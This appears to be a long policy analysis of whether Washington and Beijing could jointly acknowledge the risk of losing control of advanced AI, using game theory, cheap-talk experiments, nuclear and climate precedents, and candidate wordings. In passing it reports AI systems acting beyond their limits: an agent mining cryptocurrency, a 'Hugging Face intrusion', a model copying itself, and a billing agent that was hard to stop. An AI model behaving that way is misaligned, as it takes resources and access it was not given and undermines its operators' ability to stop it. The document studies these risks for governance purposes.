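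Fudan's own researchers suggest a way around this, which is to handle crisis communication, misuse and emergency response through bilateral channels and inclusive governance through multilateral ones. The United States and China have combined bilateral and multilateral diplomacy before. Their joint announcement on climate change in November 2014 came a year before the Paris Agreement and repeated the UN principle that richer and poorer countries have different responsibilities. Few developing countries would lose anything if the two governments acknowledged that their companies' systems might get out of control.

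### Distant catastrophe and present jobs

Yuyuan Tantian's commentary also claims that the two sides mean different things by "major risk". It says Americans worry about whether AI will bring devastating disaster to human society, while the Chinese side worries about concrete risks when people use AI. American participants in unofficial dialogues had repeatedly asked whether Chinese companies, experts and ordinary people feared that AI might one day control humans.

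Employment is an obvious present concern. The official unemployment rate among Chinese people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, reached 18.9% in August 2025. That November, Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, warned a conference in Wuzhen that AI might start taking people's jobs within five to ten years and could take over the rest of their work within twenty. An official responsible for social stability might well consider unemployment more urgent than the risk of a model copying itself.

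But this contrast is too simple. The commentary's example of American thinking is a list of seven kinds of risk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which includes concrete risks such as discrimination, privacy and economic harm. The commentary also asks the governments to agree on which model behaviours count as serious loss of control, which suggests that the danger is not only an American concern.

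Chinese specialists who take loss of control seriously do not seem to think they must choose between it and other AI concerns. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua lists both the loss of control over AI agents and the effects on employment among the subjects for cooperation. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. Huang Jing, a professor at Shanghai International Studies University, told Phoenix TV on the day of the Washington summit that out-of-control AI would threaten all of humanity.

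The Hugging Face intrusion also weakens the claim that the danger is speculative, because it was a concrete failure with a real victim.

### What admitting failure might expose

Chinese companies have reason to be careful about telling foreigners when something goes wrong. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a program that much of the internet relied on, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly. Rules that had taken effect that September gave companies two days to report such flaws to the ministry and restricted what they could tell organisations abroad before the flaws were made public.

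A company whose model had escaped would probably remember that case. Telling an American counterpart first would risk angering the ministry and might embarrass state bodies that use the model. Chinese officials also have to consider how Washington would use the information. Chow reported that former American officials promoted the dialogue as a source of insight into Beijing's "risks and vulnerabilities". That is a good argument in Washington, but it is likely to make Chinese security officials who read it more wary of the dialogue.

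A joint acknowledgment would expose very little, however, because it can describe a kind of failure without naming a company or system. The incident channel, which Beijing has already accepted, could reveal much more. Researchers linked to Alibaba published the case of their cryptocurrency-mining agent themselves, and the incidents already on record would embarrass Washington more than Beijing.

### Who takes which side

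The foreign ministry publicly favours dialogue but prefers to present it as covering more than danger. Its May announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), referred to promoting development, improving governance and contributing to human civilisation, but did not mention risk. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* likens China's approach to the one it took in past climate talks, which Beijing valued partly because they steadied the wider relationship. It argues that the American side treated the 2024 talks as a specialised channel for managing security risks.

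The commerce ministry is the most combative in public, partly because its job includes responding to American trade restrictions. The Cyberspace Administration oversees the standards committee that wrote about AI competing with humans for control, so its technical staff would probably find the substance of a joint acknowledgment easiest to accept. The Ministry of State Security would presumably have a say in anything that exposed weaknesses, but its public messages are mostly warnings about spies and leaks.

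Companies rarely comment on diplomacy, and their interests are mixed. Lee writes that China's leading AI firms want American computing power for work that domestic chips can't yet do well, so they would gain from calmer relations. But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the company's ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. A firm with that goal may not want its government to call superintelligence potentially catastrophic.

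In their published work, scholars differ mostly on conditions and scope. Xiao considers a sweeping cooperation framework unrealistic and prefers narrow subjects, such as testing and incidents. Cai includes loss of control among the subjects for talks, but warns against using safety as an excuse to restrict civilian AI and open models. A May essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the security services, warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. The think tank's earlier essay on AI security did not mention such a scenario, so at least some people near the security establishment now write about the danger openly.

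None of this proves what Xi's advisers tell him. Scholars who publish in English or meet Americans in unofficial dialogues are more likely than their colleagues to favour talks, and those who oppose talks can stay silent. Officials may also approve an essay because it sends a useful signal. Da Wei, a prominent Chinese expert on the United States, published an optimistic essay before the September summit. Semafor's *Prominent Chinese scholar signals optimism over Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that a former head of China analysis at the CIA thought Beijing had probably approved it. If so, the essay is better evidence of what Beijing wanted Americans to believe than of a debate inside the government.

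### Why Beijing may prefer to speak alone

When Xi alone calls for human control of AI, he gets the credit. Trump's resistance makes China look like the more responsible power, which helps Beijing with the countries it is courting. If the two leaders issued a joint statement, Xi would share the credit with Trump, and China would no longer look more responsible than the United States on this issue.

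Acknowledging the risk of losing control would also make it harder for China to defend its companies. When the commerce ministry protested against the American ban in October, it said that China ensures AI remains "safe, controllable, and reliable". If Beijing then signed a statement admitting that developers might lose control of their systems, American officials could quote it to justify banning Chinese models. Beijing could quote it against American models too, but would gain less because it has fewer of them to ban.

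Beijing does not appear to have set conditions for a joint acknowledgment. In the wider relationship, it has asked Washington to revoke its restrictions on Chinese AI companies, resume consultation on chips and stop treating AI as a field where each side guards against the other. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their relationship should rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Yuyuan Tantian wants China to have a proper share in writing the rules.

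The request about chips would require a substantial concession from Washington, and its recent conduct suggests that it will refuse. Washington could, however, agree to equal authorship while giving up almost nothing. If American officials brought a finished text to the next round and asked China to sign, they would confirm Cai's complaint, even if Beijing had already published every sentence in it.

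## What a shared acknowledgment would change

A joint acknowledgment would not oblige either government to do anything. Game theorists would call it cheap talk, a message that requires no sacrifice to send and binds no one. Critics can reasonably ask what such a message is worth, and economists have studied that question for decades using mathematical models and experiments in which volunteers play games for money. The United States has also signed comparable statements with both Moscow and Beijing.

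### How a sentence could matter

Suppose American officials privately believe that China's leaders fear losing control of AI, and Chinese officials believe the same of Washington. That belief alone is of little use to either side. An American official deciding whether to support a delay also needs to know what Beijing expects Washington to do, because a Chinese government that expects the Americans to press ahead will probably press ahead too. If both governments publicly issue the same statement, each knows the other's position and knows that the other knows its own. Separate speeches are less effective because each side can dismiss the other's as hype or diplomacy.

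A shared acknowledgment would also make it safer for officials to propose cooperation. A civil servant who suggests working with the other side on the loss of control of AI risks looking naive in Washington or disloyal in Beijing. Once the leaders have acknowledged the danger, that official can quote them. But the acknowledgment would not set a budget or a deadline, so leaders who want work done would have to order it separately.

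Agreed wording can also save time in later talks, because negotiators don't have to argue again about whether the danger exists. The Bletchley Declaration could have done this for the United States and China, but so far it has not.

### A game of restraint and racing

A simple game shows when the first of these effects could matter. Each government can either hold back a powerful model until tests show that its operators can stop it (restraint) or release it without waiting (racing). The points are invented and stand for how much each government values the result, with the American score first.

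| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both governments do best if both restrain, but a government that restrains alone gets nothing. If Washington thinks Beijing will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is more than two thirds. A government that wants mutual restraint but sees only a 60% chance of it will still race.

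Economists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. A message can help here, because the obstacle is doubt about whether the other player will cooperate.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The expected value of racing is then 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2. Restraint would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible because *p* is a probability. Each government races even if it is certain that the other will restrain, so no statement helps.

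Repeated play could sustain restraint in the second game. If each government would respond to a betrayal by racing permanently, a lone racer gains 1 point once and loses 2 points in every later round. Any government that values the next round at more than a third of the present one would therefore do worse by racing. But restraint would then depend on fear of retaliation, and each side would have to be able to see what the other was doing. Repetition would not help if one victory ended the contest, which seems to be how Trump sees AI.

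The governments' choices therefore depend heavily on whether they value racing alone at 3 or 5. A government that believes a rushed system could escape its operators' control has less to gain from being first, so an honest acknowledgment of that risk is evidence that it values racing alone at closer to 3. The acknowledgment cannot lower that value, but evidence such as the Hugging Face intrusion might.

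### What a signature reveals

A sincere government, as the term is used here, would show restraint if it expected the other to do the same, while an insincere one would race regardless. In a hypothetical case, Beijing initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington is sincere, and sincere governments sign an acknowledgment 90% of the time and insincere ones 60%. Out of 100 governments, half of them sincere, 45 sincere and 30 insincere ones would sign. Since 45 of the 75 signatories are sincere, Washington's signature would raise Beijing's estimate from 50% to 60%.

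That is a real change, but the belief is still below the two thirds that restraint requires. If insincere governments sign only 30% of the time, 45 of the 60 signatories are sincere, and the belief rises to 75%. Beijing can then show restraint, provided it also thinks Washington trusts it. With these starting odds, a signature is enough only if insincere governments sign less than 45% of the time.

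A refusal can be more informative than a signature. In the first case, 5 sincere governments and 20 insincere ones refuse, so a refusal lowers the probability that a government is sincere from 50% to 20%. This is a reason not to propose a text publicly before knowing that the other side will accept it.

The objections in both capitals could make a signature better evidence of sincerity, as long as signing is more awkward for a government that plans to race. Trump would have to explain his "hoax" posts, and Beijing would give critics a sentence to quote whenever a Chinese company released a reckless model. If the wording is so mild that every government would sign it, the belief in the calculation stays at 50%. The Lima sentence on nuclear decisions probably revealed little for this reason. A government that signs sincerely can also change its mind later, as may have happened with the 2015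 cyber agreement.

### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that in some stag hunts an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness (2000), *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*). In the first game above, a government that plans to race gets 3 points if the other restrains and 2 if the other races. It therefore wants the other to restrain, and will promise restraint to encourage it. A government that plans to restrain will make the same promise, so the other government cannot tell from the promise whether it will restrain.

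The economist Joseph Farrell found this argument compelling if players choose their move before their message, but much less clear if they speak first. A player who speaks first and expects others to believe a promise of restraint does best by keeping it, since keeping it yields 4 and breaking it yields 3.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, gave a more formal reply. In their model, neither government knows how much an arms race would harm the other. A simple example shows how fear then spreads. A government scores zero under mutual restraint, loses 4 points if it is left behind, and gains 1 if it races alone. The race itself takes away between 0 and 3 points, with every value equally likely.

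A third of governments have a cost below 1 and race whatever the other does. A government with a cost of 1.5 would prefer mutual restraint, but restraint carries a one-in-three risk of losing 4 points, an average loss of about 1.3. Racing loses only about 0.8 on average, so this government races too. So does every other government with a cost below 2, which brings the share that race to two thirds. Restraint is then so risky that the remaining third also race, even though two thirds of all governments would prefer mutual restraint.

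Baliga and Sjöström showed that talk can almost eliminate such a race if governments that would race regardless are rare enough. Those governments pose as doves, while the most peaceful governments sincerely call themselves doves. Governments in between mainly want to match the other side, so they talk tough to find out what it will do. If both sides talk tough, both can hold back, because a government that would race regardless would have posed as a dove. If both sides call themselves doves, the peaceful ones can risk trusting each other as long as few doves are only posing.

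This arrangement can tolerate some liars, which is useful because a joint text may well attract them. Baliga and Sjöström's example is Hitler, who signed a 1935 accord with Britain limiting the German fleet to 35% of Britain's, without intending to respect it. But the liars have to be few, and one in three, as in the numbers above, would be too many. An American who believes that Beijing would race regardless can accept the model and still expect nothing from talk. Baliga and Sjöström (2011) later added, in *The Hobbesian Trap*, that a third party can use cheap talk to inflame the same fears.

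### What volunteers did

Charness tested Aumann's argument on 252 people in Barcelona, most of them students. They played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. In the main version, one player in each pair told the other in writing which move they intended to make, and then both chose. Both players cooperated in 86% of cases, compared with 16% when nobody could send a message. Under one set of payoffs, cooperating made sense only if the partner was more than two-thirds likely to cooperate, as in the game above. Even then, messages raised the rate from 21% to 84%.

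When Charness made senders choose their move before writing the message, cooperation fell to 38%, though some groups cooperated almost completely and others hardly at all. Farrell's distinction therefore seems to matter in practice. This is awkward for Washington and Beijing because their companies have already bought the chips and built the data centres, so each government may suspect that the other decided what to do before drafting the acknowledgment.

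In a prisoner's dilemma, 79% of Charness's senders promised to cooperate, and those who promised did so only about one time in ten.

Earlier results in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) favour Aumann. The 160 volunteers in Manchester used computers, and both players announced their intentions at the same time. In one game, a player who chose the safe option earned the same whatever the partner did, and pairs who agreed to cooperate both did so 93% of the time. In a second game, such a player gained if the partner cooperated, as in Aumann's argument, and the figure was 25%. Messages in the second game also led more people to trust partners who let them down, as the share of rounds in which only one player cooperated rose from 27% to 47%.

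Charness repeated the second Manchester game in Barcelona with a written message from one player, and 84% of pairs cooperated. The payoffs therefore can't explain the whole difference. The number of players who communicated, the written format or the choice of participants may have mattered, but Charness could not tell which.

*Communication in stag hunt games* (Agranov, 2024) reports a similar online experiment with 136 Americans that varied who gained from cooperation. Messages worked very well when both players gained equally, and poorly when only one gained. In the unequal game, players mostly followed the messages they received, but senders proposed cooperation less than half the time.

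The table shows how often both players took the cooperative option.

| Experiment | Game and messages | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness | Stag hunt, one player writes, then both choose | 16% | 86% |
| Charness | Stag hunt, sender chooses before writing | 16% | 38% |
| Charness | Prisoner's dilemma, one player writes | Not tested | 2% |
| Clark and colleagues | Stag hunt where Aumann's objection does not apply, both announce | 2% | 70% |
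| Clark and colleagues | Stag hunt where it applies, both announce | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Agranov | Equal gains, one player announces | 20% | 90% |
| Agranov | Equal gains, both announce | 20% | 51% |
| Agranov | Only one player gains, one announces | 2% | 27% |
| Agranov | Only one player gains, both announce | 2% | 28% |

A joint statement looks most like the versions in which both players announce, which did worse in Agranov's equal game. But Russell Cooper and colleagues, in *Communication in coordination games* (1992), found two-way messages more effective than one-way messages in a stag hunt to which Aumann's objection does not apply. Negotiators can also exchange drafts, whereas these volunteers each sent one message without seeing the other's.

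Agranov's unequal game is probably the one that most closely resembles current politics. Chinese commentators suspect that restraint would preserve the American lead, while many in Washington think it would let China catch up. If either government believes the gains would go to the other side, the most likely failure is that it never proposes a joint text.

The volunteers mostly stated what they intended to do, whereas two governments that acknowledged a danger would give a reason for restraint without promising any. Dugar and Shahriar (2018), in *Restricted and free-form cheap-talk and the scope for efficient coordination*, found that statements of intention alone did not improve results in their stag hunt games. When players could write whatever they liked, most gave a reason for choosing the cooperative option. That suggests people find a bare promise inadequate, though the players' reasons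 concerned money and not a shared danger.

*Communication in Games*, Agranov's review of the field, reports that talking face to face raises cooperation even in prisoner's dilemmas, where bare statements of intention do little or nothing. The theory's prediction for the second game is thus too strict for real people. Heads of government also meet face to face, but they then return to ministries, companies and voters who did not take part in the talks.

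All these experiments involved small sums and strangers, so the percentages are weak evidence of how two governments would behave. The experiments are better evidence of which conditions help or hinder talk.

### Reagan and Gorbachev, 1985

On 21 November 1985, after meeting in Geneva, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also said that any conflict between their countries could have "catastrophic consequences" and that neither country would seek military superiority (Reagan Library, 1985).

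Reagan had already used the sentence in his January 1984 State of the Union address, and in March 1985 Gorbachev had written to him privately that a nuclear war would be catastrophic for both sides. The two men therefore learned little from the sentence about each other's stated views, but both governments now held the position publicly and together.

Reagan and Gorbachev's joint statement was almost improvised. According to the National Security Archive (2005), a research institute in Washington, the two sides arrived without a draft because the Americans had objected to preparing one. Gorbachev failed to get Reagan to give up his planned missile defences, but at home he repeatedly emphasised the statement's anti-war language. The USSR Supreme Soviet, the country's legislature, called the understanding "extremely important". Soviet officials who wanted arms cuts could then cite both their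 own leader and the American president.

In a 1985 joint statement, the United States and the Soviet Union declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." They signed a treaty abolishing their intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 1987, repeated the sentence in a joint statement in Moscow in 1988, and signed a treaty cutting their long-range arsenals in 1991. In *A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought*, the London-based European Leadership Network credits the 1985 statement with having "paved the way" for such treaties.

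That probably gives the sentence too much credit. Hunt and Reynolds, in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, describe other causes already at work. Military spending took 20 to 30% of Soviet output, and Gorbachev needed to cut it to pay for reform at home. Reagan felt freer to negotiate after his re-election, and the two governments had agreed to resume arms talks in January 1985, before Gorbachev took power. The sentence did not stop either side from arming. The Soviet stockpile was still growing in 1986, according to independent estimates, and Reagan abandoned the limits of an earlier, unratified arms treaty that year.

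A less famous paragraph of the Geneva statement is easier to connect with a result. In it, the two sides agreed that experts would study centres for reducing nuclear risk. In September 1987 they signed an agreement to set up the centres, which they used to exchange notifications about missiles. American senators had proposed such centres before the summit, but the summit gave officials an instruction to work on the idea. That instruction was separate from the famous sentence, which by itself might not have led to the centres.

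### Five nuclear powers, 2022

On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France affirmed the sentence together. Their doing so was unlikely to reveal much by then, because Biden and Vladimir Putin had repeated it in June 2021, and Putin and Xi had also done so. The European Leadership Network wrote that year that France and Britain were the only holdouts among the five, and that the formula was "trivial" if taken literally.

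Seven weeks after the joint statement, Russia invaded Ukraine. Within days Putin put Russian nuclear forces on higher alert, and in February 2023 he suspended Russia's part in the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. China kept expanding its arsenal, which the Pentagon estimated at more than 400 warheads in 2021 and more than 600 by mid-2024.

None of this strictly contradicts the sentence, since a government can believe that nobody would win a nuclear war and still threaten others with one. But it shows that signing the sentence was little evidence of what a government was about to do. A government planning nuclear threats was about as willing to sign as any other, which in the earlier calculation leaves beliefs unchanged.

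The sentence "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" may have been useful after Russia invaded Ukraine. When Biden met Xi in Bali in November 2022, the White House reported that the two had reiterated the principle and opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in Ukraine. American officials could present it as a principle that Moscow had already accepted. No country has used a nuclear weapon in the war, but deterrence and the military drawbacks of using one are enough to explain that.

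### The climate announcement of 2014

In a joint announcement in Beijing on 12 November 2014, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping called climate change "one of the greatest threats facing humanity" and stated targets for both countries. The United States intended to cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, and to get about 20% of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels by then. The announcement was therefore more than an acknowledgment, though neither country could enforce the other's targets.

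Of the three cases, the November 2014 US-China climate announcement best supports the idea that agreed words give later talks a starting point. The two governments added "in light of different national circumstances" to the old UN principle that countries have different responsibilities. This let Washington argue that a country's duties should change as it grows richer, without requiring Beijing to give up the principle. A UN climate conference adopted nearly the same phrase a month later, and it appears in the Paris Agreement of December 2015. The United States and China formally joined that agreement together in September 2016.

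Other factors could explain the targets and the success in Paris. Smog had made coal a political problem for Beijing, and Chinese coal use was already levelling off. In the United States, cheap gas was replacing coal, and Obama had proposed limits on emissions from power plants five months before the announcement. European governments had adopted their own target in October. The two countries might well have announced similar targets separately, but it is harder to explain how the shared phrase would have reached the Paris text without the joint announcement.

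The announcement could not bind Obama's successor. In June 2017 Trump said the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, while China stayed in.

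## Wordings that both governments might sign

Most people who want the United States and China to jointly acknowledge the risk of losing control of advanced AI have described the statement they want but not drafted it. Their proposals from 2024 to 2026 still contain phrases that negotiators could borrow. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a principle that he wants the G20 countries to adopt.

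### Proposals from American, Chinese and mixed groups

Shortly before the September 2026 summit, Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz of the Center for American Progress made the most direct American proposal, a joint text in which Trump and Xi would affirm "their concerns about risks from misalignment and loss of control". The word "concerns" is useful because a government can be concerned about a danger it thinks unlikely.

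The rest of the proposal was harder to accept. The presidents would also have promised talks on "pacing the frontier", or moderating the speed of AI development. Bessent had already said on 8 September, "We can't pause", because he thought China would not. China's foreign ministry said American warnings about rapid development would only disrupt global governance, according to BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*. The presidents issued no joint statement on AI. The September lists contained versions of two other ideas the think tank had proposed, an emergency line and a date for further talks, though there is no evidence that negotiators took them from the think tank.

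Shortly before the talks, the Chinese broadcaster CCTV set two conditions in a post that the Center for American Progress discussed. The governments should separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and Washington should first prove that any rules would bind its own companies equally. Meeting the first condition would take long negotiation, but the wording "advanced AI systems, wherever developed" could partly meet the second.

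The wording that Singer suggested in May, "that the most extreme risks are real", would be easier to sign. But his essay is largely about misuse, and both governments could accept the phrase while thinking only of terrorists.

Three American specialists, two of them former national security officials, discussed loss of control with Chinese officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) define it as the risk that systems become "too autonomous and too capable for humans to reliably oversee and correct". This definition describes the danger without accusing any country or company. The three came home convinced there was a basis for structured dialogue, but they did not report any official's reaction to the definition.

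On the Chinese side, Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, proposes starting with the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons and asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt it too. For civilian AI, he lists "loss of control over advanced AI systems" among the two countries' shared challenges and suggests that they see themselves as "co-risk bearers". The Chinese government has not adopted that term. But Concordia AI noted that just before the May summit, the Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, called AI safety risks and climate change shared challenges for the two countries.

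The scientists' Venice statement of 2024 is still the nearest thing to a finished text, but neither government has endorsed it. Another phrase worth borrowing appears in the version in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which says developers must show "domestic authorities" that their systems will not cross red lines. An American official worried about global regulators and a Chinese official worried about sovereignty could both accept that phrase.

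Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly session that opened in September 2025. Its more than 300 prominent signatories include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's security chief Jason Clinton. The Chinese AI company Z.ai also signed. The call warns that, according to "many experts", it will become "increasingly difficult to exert meaningful human control" over AI.

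The signatories ask for much more than an acknowledgment. They want governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026, though the campaign leaves scientists and diplomats to choose the prohibitions in later talks. Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have responded officially, and governments had reached no such agreement by early December.

Some specialists would rather not negotiate a text. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) prefer a modest exchange of technical practices. Matt Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country builds its own safeguards and learns from the other's. Either approach would avoid a public failure to agree on wording. The two governments could still publish the same sentence separately, much as they published their September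 lists.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on that principle. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
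- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The principle has the same weakness as Xi's usual formula, which is that it states a goal without naming a threat. The first guardrail is clearer because it covers both misalignment and the ability to intervene. Burnham also named the threat, warning of a "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself in ways people might be unable to control.

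He based the warning partly on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the institute's leaders wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current techniques would keep more capable systems safe.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have replied publicly to the plan by 5 December. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham had already presented Britain as an "honest broker" in September.

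Washington has accepted domestic versions of some of this. The accord Trump signed with six companies provides for outside auditors, and the September lists include a channel on incidents. Trump could still object to an international version as "globalist".

Beijing might welcome the forum more than a plan from a group of American allies. China is a full member of the G20, and in August its foreign ministry opposed "camp-based confrontation" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). Beijing may be less comfortable with outside experts inspecting Chinese developers.

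### Four sentences compared

The sentences in the table are illustrations, and neither government has proposed them in this form. The comparison assumes both governments would publish the chosen sentence in a single joint statement rather than in separate texts.

| Illustration | AI's own behaviour as the cause? | Beyond weapons? | Catastrophic harm? | Main objection in Washington | Main objection in Beijing |
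|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Advanced AI carries risks." | No; it could mean misuse | Yes | No | It may invite regulation | Washington may use it to justify restrictions on Chinese technology |
| B. "Humans must remain in control of AI." | Implied at most | Yes | No | It repeats Xi's phrase, and "control" may suggest regulation | Xi would have to share the credit |
| C. "AI systems may act beyond human control." | Yes | Yes | No | It conflicts with Trump's "hoax" posts | Washington could quote it against Chinese AI products |
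| D. "AI systems may act beyond human control. Such loss of control could be catastrophic and is a shared concern." | Yes | Yes | Yes | It may strengthen calls to slow development | It may support a freeze that preserves the American lead |

Sentence A would add almost nothing to what the presidents accepted at Lima, though it would be firmer than the September lists.

Sentence B is probably the easiest to agree on, since Xi and Bessent already use similar words. But each government could sign it with a different kind of control in mind, and neither would have admitted that control might fail.

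Xi came closer to admitting this in Shanghai. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that studies AI risk, quotes an English version of his remarks in which he said countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". A joint sentence using "forestall" would fall between B and C, because it would imply that loss of control could happen.

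Sentence C is the weakest of the four that would count as a joint acknowledgment. Its wording is too broad, though, because "beyond human control" could describe an AI that has merely ignored an instruction. Using the term "loss of control" instead would not make the meaning clear. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, said participants in the dialogue with Tsinghua had not agreed on what that term meant, according to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026).

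Drafters could instead describe the event: "AI systems may act in ways that people cannot readily correct or stop." The hospital's billing agent would meet that description only once the technicians had trouble stopping it. A Chinese translator could render the sentence without *shikong* ("out of control"), which has other meanings.

B and C can also be combined, as in "Because AI systems may act in ways that people cannot readily correct or stop, humans must remain in control of them." This would keep Beijing's preferred formula and give a reason for it. Trump might find it easier to sign than C alone, because it ends with a goal he could claim to be meeting, but he would still have to accept the first half.

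Sentence D answers all four questions. "Could be" gives no probability, so an official who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely could sign it honestly. "Shared concern" would make it harder for Beijing to present the danger as a failing of OpenAI, or for Washington to blame Chinese models. Beijing might ask to add a line saying that neither side will use the risk to restrict the other's technology. American supporters of export controls would surely reject that line, and the dispute could prevent agreement on any of the text.

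For now, Washington would probably find C and D harder to sign than Beijing would, because Chinese officials have already published similar language and Trump would have to contradict his own posts.

### Drafting devices and what they cost

Even a seemingly easy sentence can take a lot of work to negotiate. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the Lima sentence may sound like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit", but that with the Chinese government there is no such thing. Negotiators can make a sentence easier to accept in several ways, each of which weakens it differently.

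The two governments can cite an earlier text, with an opening such as "recalling the principles that G20 leaders welcomed in Osaka in 2019". This would suit Trump and Xi, who were both there, but the Osaka phrase about "human determination" is much milder than any warning about losing control. "Recalling" the principles would also only mention them, whereas "reaffirming" them would mean accepting them again.

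The two governments could attribute the claim to scientists, as in "noting scientists' warnings that people may lose control of advanced AI". Chinese writers already cite scientists in this way. According to Concordia AI, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations cited the *International AI Safety Report* in its May essay. But a government can note a warning without saying that it agrees. The 2021 climate declaration avoided this problem by using the word "alarmed", and even "concerned by" would commit the two governments to a view of their own.

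Statements on AI already commonly mention its benefits alongside its risks. Doing so reassures companies, suits China's emphasis on development, and makes a statement harder to portray as a call to stop building AI. But it also makes a catastrophe sound like an ordinary drawback to weigh against faster growth. Drafters could reduce this problem by putting the benefits in a separate sentence.

The smallest concession would be a clause stating that the statement creates no duty to regulate and that each country will decide its own policy. An acknowledgment creates no such duty anyway, so the clause would barely weaken the acknowledgment of the danger. It would make the statement somewhat less useful politically, because opponents of new safety rules could quote it.

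### The G20 meeting in Miami

G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. According to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026), Trump said Xi would attend, which would give them their fourth meeting of the year. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that Washington had removed much of the substance from the wider agenda and that sources saw the summit mainly as a place for the two presidents to meet.

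Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a collection of leaders' articles, lists "supporting super intelligence and digital innovation that benefits everyone" among the summit's themes. "Super intelligence" is the American name for AI. The title of Xi's article, "We need just, equitable artificial intelligence governance", is about fairness rather than control. Burnham's article covers AI, climate and the 2027 agenda.

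The leaders will also be able to draw on recently agreed language. At a G20 ministerial meeting in North Carolina at the start of September, the United States pressed members to avoid creating new AI rules, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). The ministers then adopted the "Carolina Principles" on emerging technologies, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "all 20 countries" had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

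The principles favour research, commercial use and existing rules, and accept new regulation only for novel problems. The Center for American Progress thought this exception could cover the problem of controlling AI. That is possible, though the ministers evidently aimed to discourage regulation.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the summit, so that governments can discuss them. It is unclear whether Trump and Xi will discuss them or hold the round of AI dialogue that both governments had announced for November. They also have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle, according to AsiaOne. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".
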